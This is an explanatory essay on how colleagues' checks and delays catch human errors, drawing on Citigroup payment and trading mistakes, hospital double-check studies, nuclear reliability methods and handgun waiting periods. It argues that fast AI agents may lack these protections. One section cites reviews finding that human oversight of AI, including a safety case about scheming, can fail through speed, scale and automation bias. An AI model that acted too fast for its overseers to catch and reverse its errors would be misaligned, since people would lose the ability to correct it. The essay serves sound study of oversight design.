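# How institutional checks and slow tempo make human decisions safe, and what fast AI agents change

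## The claim and the terms it needs

Institutional checks are the reviews, approvals and second opinions that organisations use to catch mistakes by the people who work in them. For example, a pharmacist reads a doctor's prescription before filling it, and a second bank employee looks over a transfer. Delay also helps, because many decisions take effect slowly enough that someone can notice a mistake in time to cancel the order or reverse the payment. Accident researchers have argued for decades about how much of the safety credited to careful professionals actually comes from these checks and delays. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because companies have begun to give AI systems work that people used to do with colleagues around them.

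### Error, interception and harm

In April 2024 a Citigroup employee meant to credit a client's account with $280 but credited it with about $81 trillion. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, reconstructed the event for the Financial Times from an internal account and from people who knew of it. A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to type them into a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with fifteen zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the mistake, and the payment went through at the start of the next business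 day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

It helps to distinguish how often people make errors, how often those errors are intercepted, and how often they cause harm. *Interception* means that someone or something notices an error and stops it before it does harm. In April 2024, one employee made an error, one colleague failed to intercept it, and another intercepted it before it did any harm, so anyone who looked only at losses would have missed both the error and the failed check.

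Two hypothetical clerks, Anna and Ben, process payments. Anna works alone and makes a serious mistake in one payment out of a thousand. Ben makes one in a hundred, but his colleagues catch nine out of ten of them. Both have a *residual error rate*, the share of decisions whose errors get past every check, of one in a thousand. If every uncaught mistake costs money, their employer sees the same losses from each and may well conclude that they are equally careful. But if Ben is moved to a desk with no colleagues, he will do ten times as much damage as Anna.

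Outsiders will find this accounting hard to do because they mostly cannot see the middle quantity. Banks call it a near miss when they process the wrong amount but recover the funds. They do not have to report near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public data exist. (Citigroup did tell two regulators about this one.) Gandel and Franklin saw an internal report that listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and thirteen the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that such events were unusual in the industry, but nobody can say how unusual without data from the other banks.

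*Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a Citigroup spokesperson as saying that the bank could not have executed a payment of that size, so the third employee cannot be credited with saving it $81 trillion. This is the bank's own claim, but it is believable because the sum is larger than any country's yearly output. The size probably also made the error easy to spot. A credit of $28,000 instead of $280 might not have disturbed the account balances enough for anyone to look. Checks can also cause errors, and this one began when the sanctions screen pushed four harmless payments onto an awkward back-up form.

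### The same slip with less time

Another typing error at Citigroup turned out differently. In August 2020 the bank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but wired them about $894 million. According to the case summary on Midpage (2022), a legal research site, the bank found the error the next day and sent recall notices, and recipients returned about $385 million. But the money was already in the recipients' accounts, and some wanted to keep it. A district court at first let them. *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (Dickinson Law, 2022) estimates that the ruling would have cost Citibank $500 million if it had stood. It was later reversed, but Shibu notes that the bank needed two years of legal action to get most of the money back.

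The third case comes from London, where on 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million worth of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the FCA, the British financial regulator, gives a minute-by-minute account. At 08:56 the order system displayed 711 warning messages in a single pop-up window. The trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and overrode every warning that the system allowed a trader to override. Other controls, including hard blocks that no trader can override, stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. While it ran, further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.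 Several European share indices had dropped for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

More than 99 percent of that order never reached a buyer. The blocks were a large part of the reason, along with the slow release of orders and the trader's own cancellation. The colleagues assigned to monitor trading did not help in time. The desk covering for a monitoring team on leave escalated none of the alerts, and a separate risk team sent its email at 09:31, about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled.

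A mistake in a calculation can leave more room for correction than a mistake in a trade. *Itt az évtized botránya?* (November 2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes how Citigroup's London subsidiary understated its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold, by $35 billion. A trading unit had used a formula that the Bank of England had not approved. An employee raised the matter, and the parent company could still repair the shortfall, with $3 billion of new capital. The bank maintains that the subsidiary never fell below its minimum requirement.

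The three typing errors were similar, and nothing suggests that the trader in London was more careless than the payments employee. The outcomes differed because of what other people and systems caught and how soon the consequences became hard to reverse.

### The claim, and why AI agents come into it

A decision-maker's *surroundings* are the colleagues, reviews, procedures and delays around them. *Tempo* is how fast decisions follow one another and take effect, relative to how fast others can notice and respond. For example, a ninety-minute response was quick enough for an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledgers, but a fourteen-minute response was too slow for a sale of shares.

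The claim is that human decisions are as safe as they are partly because other people check them, and partly because errors unfold slowly enough for someone, often the person who erred, to undo them. AI agents may have neither protection, in which case an agent that errs exactly as often as a person could do considerably more harm.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment software, with little or no human input between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes agents from systems that answer a question and stop. An agent chooses intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without asking for approval at every stage. The people who deploy an agent decide how much freedom it has. That freedom is separate from how reliably the agent uses it, since people can give broad permissions to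 a system that does long tasks badly.

In research on cautious AI, a *mentor* is the human or trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) to which an agent hands a decision when it is unsure. Some proposals call an agent safe because it does no worse than its mentor. But if the mentor's good record is partly due to the mentor's colleagues, an agent without such colleagues could make the same decisions and still end up with a worse record.

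One reason to suspect that agents lack these protections is their speed and volume of output. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety argument from the AI company Google DeepMind that relied in part on human oversight. The reviewers found the comparison between AI systems and human employees weak, because AI systems can act faster and at greater scale, they can produce more output than people can realistically review, and their errors are more likely to have a common cause. A thousand copies of one model might all misread a form in the same way, whereas a thousand human clerks would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the system's decisions, often impractical, sometimes because decisions happen too quickly, and gives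 the example of a chat application with millions of users. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves, which would weaken a human check even where there is time for one.

Another reason is that people designed the existing checks for people. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes this point about science, whose institutions developed around the capacities and limits of human researchers. Principles that work for human institutions may also work for agents, but this needs testing.

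All of this is argument rather than measurement. It gives good reason to say that fast AI agents "may have neither protection", but it does not establish how many checks the agents now in use have.

### Wiener's argument from speed

The part of the claim about tempo predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, observed that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. This can cause trouble even if the machines are no more intelligent than people. If a machine finishes its task before anyone understands how it did so, people can still criticise it, but their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Human slowness can therefore make human control ineffective, even when people still have the power to intervene. Wiener concluded that our understanding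 of machines should develop in step with their performance.

His first illustration is a car that may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger, react and stop. The driver knows what to do and has a working brake, and lacks only enough time between seeing the wall and hitting it.

The other illustration is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out and cannot make it stop. The master returns when the boy is about to drown. Wiener writes that if the boy had had to look for the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The apprentice is worse off than the driver because he has to discover the remedy while the water rises. In the fable, he is saved because a more competent person arrives in time. The fable therefore illustrates both halves of the claim about human safety, though Wiener uses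 it only for the half about time.

Control requires timely information as well as the ability to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signal of the body's position. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener adds a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, who learns six months too late that production should have stopped. Nothing in the factory moves at superhuman speed, but the bottles pile up faster than the news reaches the owner, so tempo has to be a comparison of speeds rather than a single speed. Wiener considers the danger worst where the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete.

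Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener discusses in the same article, replied in Science that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer (reprinted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). This is a good reply to the fear that machines will develop a will of their own, which Wiener invited with his talk of slaves and genies, but it does not address the argument from speed. The algorithm in London had no will and carried out exactly the instruction it had received, and the risk team's email still came too late. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" by events. Perhaps they were, but the absence of harm does not show how much of the credit belonged to the computers and how much to the people who worked around them.

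Wiener's condition has recently returned as a requirement for governing AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) names three conditions of meaningful human control: authority to intervene inside the organisation, independent oversight from outside it, and "temporal capacity", meaning enough time to use either while intervention can still change the outcome.

### What would count against the claim

The claim would fail if people were as accurate alone as they are with colleagues. A test would compare similar people making similar decisions with and without their colleagues, and count errors as well as losses. But removing the check may also change how people behave. Someone who knows that nobody will review a decision may take more care, which would mean that some of the errors the check used to catch came from carelessness it had encouraged.

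The claim would also fail, or at least be much weaker, if checks caught few errors. Some of the evidence from Citigroup suggests that they do catch few. The official assigned to check the $81 trillion payment did not stop it, and 711 warnings did not stop the trader. If most checks are like these, organisations could drop them with little loss of safety, and the good record would be due to the individuals or to delay. How much a second reader adds depends heavily on whether that reader misses the same errors as the first. A few famous cases cannot settle this. It would take a count of the errors that checks catch in ordinary work, which banks do not have to publish.

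The inference to AI agents has its own weak points. An agent that made a tenth as many errors as Ben would do as well alone as Ben does among his colleagues. Agents might also have as many checks around them as people do, or more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in computer security, considers cases where a machine must act faster than anyone can consult a person, for instance to cut off a computer that is leaking data. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine may take at speed and within what bounds, allowing only actions that the organisation can reverse on a timescale it can tolerate. People would audit those actions afterwards, and any other action would have to wait for approval. An agent inside such limits would be fast and would still have checks around it. Whether the inference holds for a given agent therefore depends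 on what its deployers have put around it, not on its speed alone.

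## How a second person catches an error

To catch a colleague's mistake, a checker has to see the part of the work that is wrong, compare it with what it should be, and notice the difference. Then the checker has to speak up, and whoever can stop the work has to listen. Pilots who cross-check each other's settings and programmers who review each other's code go through the same steps. Hospitals are a good place to study these steps because a drug order usually passes from a doctor to a pharmacist to a nurse before it reaches the patient, and researchers have counted how many errors each one catches.

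### Where a check breaks down

People assigned to double-check often skip much of the check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to give an opioid safely in a mock room with planted errors and hazards. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check. Participants checked the dose more often than any other item, and 48 percent of them did so.

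A checker needs something to compare the work with. A nurse who compares a syringe with the patient's chart can catch a wrong drug in the syringe, but not a wrong order in the chart. If the nurse who prepared the syringe says it holds five milligrams of morphine and asks a colleague to confirm it, the colleague already has an answer in mind. Researchers call this a *primed* check. In an *independent* check, each nurse works through the details without telling the other what to expect.

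A second person can check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check began, so the check could have stopped them. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the faulty step together and did not recognise the error. Resuscitating a child is hurried and frightening, so these results are probably close to the worst case for double-checking.

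Speaking up is harder for some people than for others. In another simulation, researchers watched nurses work in pairs and saw junior nurses leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected. A warning can also fail if its recipient is able to dismiss it. The Citigroup trader in London dismissed every warning that the system let traders override.

A check can miss many errors even when each of its steps is reliable. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole check catches about 77 percent of errors (0.95⁵) and misses nearly a quarter.

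### Several checks in a row

Because any single check can miss errors, organisations use several in a row. The psychologist James Reason compared them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through every slice. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason sorted the holes into *active failures*, which are errors and violations by frontline workers, and *latent failures*, such as poor management decisions or flawed technical design. The comparison became very popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who told an American advisory committee in 2000 that he had once watched six conference speakers in a row show Swiss cheese diagrams.

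The arithmetic behind the picture is short. Let *e* be the share of decisions that contain an error, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the shares of errors that a first and a second check catch. The residual error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂).

For Ben, the hypothetical clerk with careful colleagues, one check leaves an error rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A second check of the same quality would lower it to 0.0001, or one payment in ten thousand.

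This formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That is usually too optimistic, because the errors the first checker missed tend to be hard to see. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version of the model that also assumes independence, in which holes open and close at random and an accident happens when they align by chance. But a latent failure can open holes in several slices at once. When a ward is short of staff, for example, both the nurse giving the drug and the nurse checking it are tired.

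### When the checker misses the same things

*Dependence* is the degree to which a checker tends to miss the same errors the first person made. Engineers who estimate accident risk in nuclear power plants needed a number for it, and most still take it from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann set out a draft of the method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) and published the final version in 1983. They treated dependence as a continuum and picked five points on it.

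The formulas below apply to any two successive tasks, such as doing a job and checking it. Let *N* be the share of errors that the checker would miss if the two tasks were independent. The formulas give the chance that the checker misses an error the first person has made. In the worked case, *N* is one in ten and the first person errs once in a hundred decisions.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With *N* = 0.1 | Residual error rate with *e* = 0.01 |
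|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0023 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas' shared form. The chance of a miss is *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *N* is the chance that an ordinary check misses the error and *a*, the degree of dependence, is one twentieth for low, one seventh for moderate and one half for high dependence. One interpretation is that the checker repeats the first person's error in a fraction *a* of cases and does an ordinary check in the rest.

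With high dependence, the checker misses at least half of the errors however good he is. Halving *N* from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower the residual error rate only from 0.0055 to 0.00525. Reducing the same checker's dependence from high to low, for example by having him calculate the dose before he sees his colleague's answer, would lower the rate to 0.00145. Adding checkers is also a poor substitute for reducing dependence. If each checker is highly dependent on the one before, it takes four of them to do slightly better than a single independent one (0.01 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0009).

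Yang and Park note that Swain and Guttmann assigned the values of *a* without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park began revising them using errors by student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent, so every pair was well above THERP's "low" level and also above its "moderate" level.

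I would not lean on these figures, as the saying goes, and neither do Yang and Park, who call the analysis preliminary.

Each estimate rests on one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. The paired actions were also steps in the same operating procedure, rather than a piece of work and a colleague's check of it. Still, dependence tended to be lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display or were different types of task. That fits the common-sense view that a check works better when the checker approaches the work in a different way.

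### What hospitals have counted

*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) covered every patient admitted to 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about incidents and read the patients' records. Colleagues of the same profession then interviewed everyone who knew about an incident. The team found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. Someone caught 91 of them (27 percent), and 87 (26 percent) contributed to an injury. Nobody caught the remaining 156, nearly half, and it was luck that they did no harm.

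The chance of catching an error depended on how many people had yet to handle the order. Staff intercepted 48 percent of the errors that doctors made in ordering drugs, 33 percent of those in transcribing the orders and 34 percent of those in the pharmacy, but only 2 percent of those that nurses made in giving the drug. Nurses made 86 percent of all interceptions but had almost nobody to catch their own errors, which were about as numerous as the doctors' (126 against 130).

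These percentages depend partly on how Leape and colleagues counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they counted one error each by the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, since each could have prevented it. Some of the nurses' errors were therefore failures to catch someone else's. But only 55 of the 264 incidents involved errors at more than one stage, and excluding all 55 would raise the nurses' 2 percent to about 3 percent at most. A bigger problem is that nurses may not have reported the doses they quietly corrected, so the true interception rates may have been higher.

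The clearest measurements of a single check come from an academic hospital's pharmacy, where observers watched technicians fill 140,755 doses over seven months. The technicians made errors in 3.6 percent of the doses, and the pharmacist who verified them caught 79 percent of these errors. About 0.75 percent of all doses (in the formula, 0.036 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0076), or about a thousand, still had an error that nobody in the pharmacy had noticed. Nearly a quarter of these undetected errors could have injured a patient.

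The evidence is much weaker for having a second nurse check a drug just before the first one gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, covers thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen examined harm to patients. The review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates.

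A large study in a Sydney children's hospital suggests why. Observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had had a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed one for 36 of these (1 percent) and a primed check for another 92.5 percent. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. (The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.) After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, which is compatible with either a modest benefit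 or a modest harm.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Where the policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses that weren't double-checked. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, perhaps because they were unsure. A check that someone requests out of doubt may get more attention than one that happens hundreds of times a day. But nobody assigned these checks at random, and nurses who had time to ask for one may also have had time to be careful.

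The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, defends the practice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agrees that high-quality studies are lacking but recommends that hospitals keep using independent checks, judiciously. This seems right but incomplete. The Sydney study can't show that independent checks fail, because it included hardly any, but it does show that a written policy, even one that explains the procedure step by step, is not enough to produce them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not mean that the check was independent.

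So checks within the same hospital system range from those that catch most errors to those that may catch almost none. Unlike the second person in a primed double-check, the pharmacist and the nurse who intercepts a doctor's order have different training from the first person, or at least a separate task, and come to the work later without being told the answer. In THERP's terms, their checks probably have lower dependence, though none of the hospital studies measured it.

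### Checks also block good decisions

Besides taking time, a check can stop something that should have gone ahead. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways to arrange a pair of people who judge proposals. In a *hierarchy*, both must approve a proposal. In a *polyarchy*, either can accept it, so a proposal that one rejects can still go to the other.

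If two people judge independently and each approves a given proposal with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*². The polyarchy rejects it only if both people do, so it accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If each person approves 90 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 81 percent of the good proposals and 1 percent of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 99 percent of the good and 19 percent of the bad. Neither arrangement is better in general, because the hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones.

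Whether a second approval is worth having depends on how common bad proposals are and how much damage they do. Suppose that, of 900 good proposals and 100 bad ones, one person working alone accepts 810 good ones and 10 bad ones. A second approval stops 9 of those 10 bad proposals, but also 81 of the good ones. It is therefore worth having only if accepting a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is plausible when the error could be a fatal overdose, but much less so when it would be a bad order of office chairs.

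In the model, a proposal that the second person rejects is lost for good, so a false alarm does more harm than it would in most workplaces. A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can phone the doctor, and if the prescription was right, the patient gets the drug a little later. Such delays can still matter, as they did with the payments that Citigroup's sanctions check held up.

### When more guards mean less safety

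Extra checks can also let more errors through. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a paper about whether hiring more guards makes nuclear facilities more secure. One of his reasons is that any new guard might help a thief. If one guard in a thousand is disloyal, and a single disloyal guard is enough to defeat the rest, then a site with ten guards has about a 1 percent chance of employing a disloyal guard, compared with 0.1 percent for a site with one guard.

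Another reason is that people may watch less closely when they know others are watching the same thing. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* mentions the same objection to double-checking in hospitals, that it diffuses responsibility. A checker who works alone and catches 90 percent of errors misses 10 percent. If two independent checkers each relax until they catch only 60 percent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. The pair does better than the single checker only if each catches more than about 68 percent.

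The first person may relax as well, which does more harm when the checker is less independent. If Ben's checker is independent and catches nine errors in ten, Ben's error rate would have to rise from 1 percent to 10 percent to cancel out the benefit. If the checker is highly dependent and catches only 45 percent of errors, a rise to about 1.8 percent would cancel it out.

Sagan's argument is strongest where one member of the added layer can cause the disaster alone, or where nobody can tell afterwards who failed to look. It is weaker for a checker who can only refuse. A pharmacist who rejects a prescription can delay treatment but cannot poison anyone by doing so. Whether a second check leads to shirking also has to be measured. In Sydney, doses with a mandatory second check had almost exactly as many errors as doses without one, so it seems more likely that the check did very little than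 that it made the nurses careless.

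## How delay catches errors

Delay can catch errors even without someone whose job is to check for them, such as a pharmacist who checks prescriptions. If there is a delay before a decision takes effect, the person who made it may reconsider, new information may arrive, or somebody else may notice a mistake.

Suppose that on Monday a surgeon wrongly books a patient for an operation on Thursday. On Tuesday she might look at the scan again and change her mind. A blood test might come back and rule the operation out, or the anaesthetist might read the file and phone her. None of this could happen if she operated on Monday. But if she goes on holiday until Thursday, no test results are due, and nobody else reads the file, the operation will still go ahead.

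Citigroup's $81 trillion payment had an empty delay of this kind, since nobody caught the error in the hours before it posted.

Reconsidering a decision is probably the least reliable of these ways to catch an error. A surgeon who rereads her own notes is checking her judgement with the same judgement, so she is likely to miss the same error the next day, though a night's sleep may help. The blood test doesn't depend on her judgement, but somebody still has to recognise that the result matters for the operation.

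### How long a delay needs to be

A toy model helps here. (It is an illustration, not a result from the literature.) Let *r* be the harm per hour that a wrong decision does once it has taken effect. Let *d* be the hours until someone detects the error, *a* the hours they then need to respond, and *o* the hours before the decision takes effect, with *d* and *o* both counted from the moment of the decision. Then

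loss = *r* × max(0, *d* + *a* − *o*).

Suppose an engineer at a water company sets a chemical dose too high. A colleague notices after 24 hours and needs 4 hours to correct it. If the new dose takes effect 72 hours after the engineer enters it, the correction is finished 44 hours before then, and customers never drink the overdosed water. Without the delay, they would receive it for 28 hours.

In this model, noticing an error an hour sooner, responding an hour sooner and waiting an hour longer each reduce the loss by the same amount, until it reaches zero. Delay beyond 28 hours prevents no further loss.

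In the model, harm builds up steadily, but real harm often doesn't. A transfer to a thief or an injection of the wrong drug does most of its harm at once, so a correction an hour later may be useless.

It also treats the detection time as known. Suppose instead that detection takes 24 hours on average, and that a colleague who hasn't yet noticed the error is as likely to notice it in one hour as in any other. The chance that the correction comes too late is then exp(−(*o* − *a*)/24), for any delay longer than *a*. With a delay of 72 hours, this is about 6 percent, even though the delay is more than twice as long as the average correction takes. The company would need a delay of about 115 hours to get below 1 percent.

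The most doubtful assumption is that the delay doesn't affect how long detection takes. People often notice errors from their effects. If the first sign of trouble is customers complaining about the taste two hours after the new dose reaches them, then *d* = *o* + 2 and the loss is *r* × (2 + *a*), however long the company waits. Only a faster response, or someone checking the setting before it takes effect, would reduce the loss.

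A Citigroup trader cancelled a mistaken share sale in London after fourteen minutes. According to the model, a fifteen-minute hold before the first sale would have prevented all the losses, but only if the trader had noticed the mistake just as quickly before any shares were sold.

### Time to diagnose a fault in a reactor

Engineers who study nuclear accidents have tried to estimate how much time helps. THERP, the method that supplied the five levels of dependence, has a table for control room operators diagnosing an abnormal event. Their chance of failure is 1 if they have only a minute, 1 in 100 with 30 minutes, and 1 in 1,000 with an hour. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces how these values passed into SPAR-H, a simpler method that first came out in 1995 and that industry and regulators use widely.

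SPAR-H starts from a base rate of failure, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action such as operating a switch. The analyst multiplies that rate by a factor for each condition that makes failure more or less likely. The 0.01 diagnosis rate is THERP's figure for 30 minutes, which is in line with a rule of thumb that operators should have half an hour before they must act.

In the 1995 version, a crew under high threat and stress has a 5 percent chance of a failed diagnosis if it has adequate time, which is five times the base rate, and a 2 percent chance if it has plenty. With inadequate time, failure is certain. The developers based these time levels on how many alarms go off together. They assumed that in half an hour a crew has plenty of time for up to four alarms and adequate time for up to six, but may run out of time with more than six.

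In the 1995 version, having more than 30 minutes did not lower a calm crew's estimated chance of error. The 1999 and 2005 versions lower the estimate when there is extra time. For example, when a reactor is shut down or at low power, a very long time to think multiplies the estimated chance of a failed diagnosis by between 0.1 and 0.01. Boring and Blackman explain that the developers chose the multipliers below 1 by expert judgement, without a direct link to THERP or to empirical data. They also warn that multiplying the factors may not be valid, since conditions such as stress and lack of time can affect each other.

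The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says that many conventional methods for estimating human reliability lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions. One of its newer methods, IDHEAS, models uncertainty about time, which the NRC lists as one of the improvements on older methods.

So although extra time almost certainly helps operators, we can't conclude that an extra half hour makes them exactly ten times as reliable. But THERP's table describes operators who are already responding to an alarm. Errors like the wrong chemical dose may not set off an alarm, and then an hour could pass without anyone starting to diagnose the problem.

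### The grace period

Reactor designers can also give operators time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines the *grace period* as the time after an incident or accident during which a safety function works without any action by staff. In the toy model, this corresponds to *o*, except that it is measured from the accident instead of from a decision.

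A reactor with large thermal inertia heats up slowly, which gives operators more time before they have to act. Wide margins between normal operation and the safety limits have the same effect. Passive systems also help because they can keep cooling a reactor without power or human action. They rely on natural processes such as convection, in which hot fluid rises and cooler fluid takes its place.

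The length of the grace period varies from plant to plant. To calculate it, engineers have to specify which accidents it covers and how much radiation people outside the plant may receive during it. Both depend on the design, the site and the licensing rules. The same plant could therefore have a long grace period for a loss of power and a much shorter one for a broken pipe.

Some people in the industry called plants with a grace period "walkaway safe". The IAEA advises against the phrase because it could suggest that staff are free to leave. Somebody has to stay and use that period to find out what went wrong.

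The definition also covers only cases where staff do nothing. An operator who misreads a gauge and closes the wrong valve in the first minute might end the grace period early. The IAEA has a separate word, "foolproof", for a design that stays safe even when well-meaning people do the wrong thing.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show directly how much harm extra time prevents. American gun laws are a better test, because many states have adopted or dropped waiting periods for handguns. A waiting period is a required delay, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it.

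Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, including the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some time in those years. The researchers compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states, a design called *difference-in-differences*. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of national changes in violence that affect all states equally. Their fullest model also adjusts for background checks, alcohol consumption, poverty, income, urbanisation and the make-up of the population.

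Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by an estimated 17 percent, or about 36 a year in an average state. The estimate's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 28 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun don't seem to have killed with something else instead.

This design can give a wrong estimate if something else, such as policing, changed in the same states at about the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at waiting periods that states had not chosen. From February 1994, the federal Brady Act required background checks on handguns bought from licensed dealers, and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. By the researchers' count, 19 states got a waiting period only because of this law. Most of the others already had one, or had instant checks that made it unnecessary.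 The estimate for 1990 to 1998 was again 17 percent.

The result is less solid than the match between the two figures suggests. For the Brady years, a model that adjusts only for state and year gives a reduction of about 10 percent, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. For the whole period, the estimated reduction falls from 17 to about 12 percent when the model keeps its other adjustments and also allows each state its own long-run trend. Gun homicides were also about 7 percent below the model's baseline in the year *before* a waiting period began, although that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

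The estimated effect also depends on how states are classified. Luca and colleagues coded 16 states differently from Ludwig and Cook's earlier study of the Brady Act, and they say these corrections helped them find a clearer effect on homicides. The changes look justified, since they cite each state's law. Even so, a true effect of a tenth seems about as plausible as one of a sixth.

The evidence on suicide is weaker. The main models show 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides. With all the adjustments and a separate trend for each state, that reduction almost disappears, and total suicides do not fall.

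Luca and colleagues suggest several reasons why waiting might prevent homicides. Anger passes, and they cite Card and Dahl's finding that domestic violence rises by 10 percent after the local football team unexpectedly loses. Someone with a temporary motive may also not bother to buy a gun that will arrive next week. In both cases, the person would have reconsidered. But the wait might also outlast the buyer's opportunity to use the gun without changing his mind. Yearly counts of deaths in each state cannot separate these explanations.

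The Brady waiting period was meant to give police time to investigate the buyer, so its effect on gun homicides might show whether delay lets someone else notice a problem. In the main models, waiting periods had a measurable effect on gun homicides and background checks did not, which suggests that the wait did something the check alone did not. However, the estimate for background checks is so imprecise that it is also compatible with a 17 percent reduction.

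In November 1998, an instant check replaced the federal waiting period for gun buyers, and many states dropped their own waiting periods because they no longer needed time to investigate buyers. If the estimates are right, dropping them saved buyers a few days but also removed a protection that did not depend on the investigation.

### What delay costs

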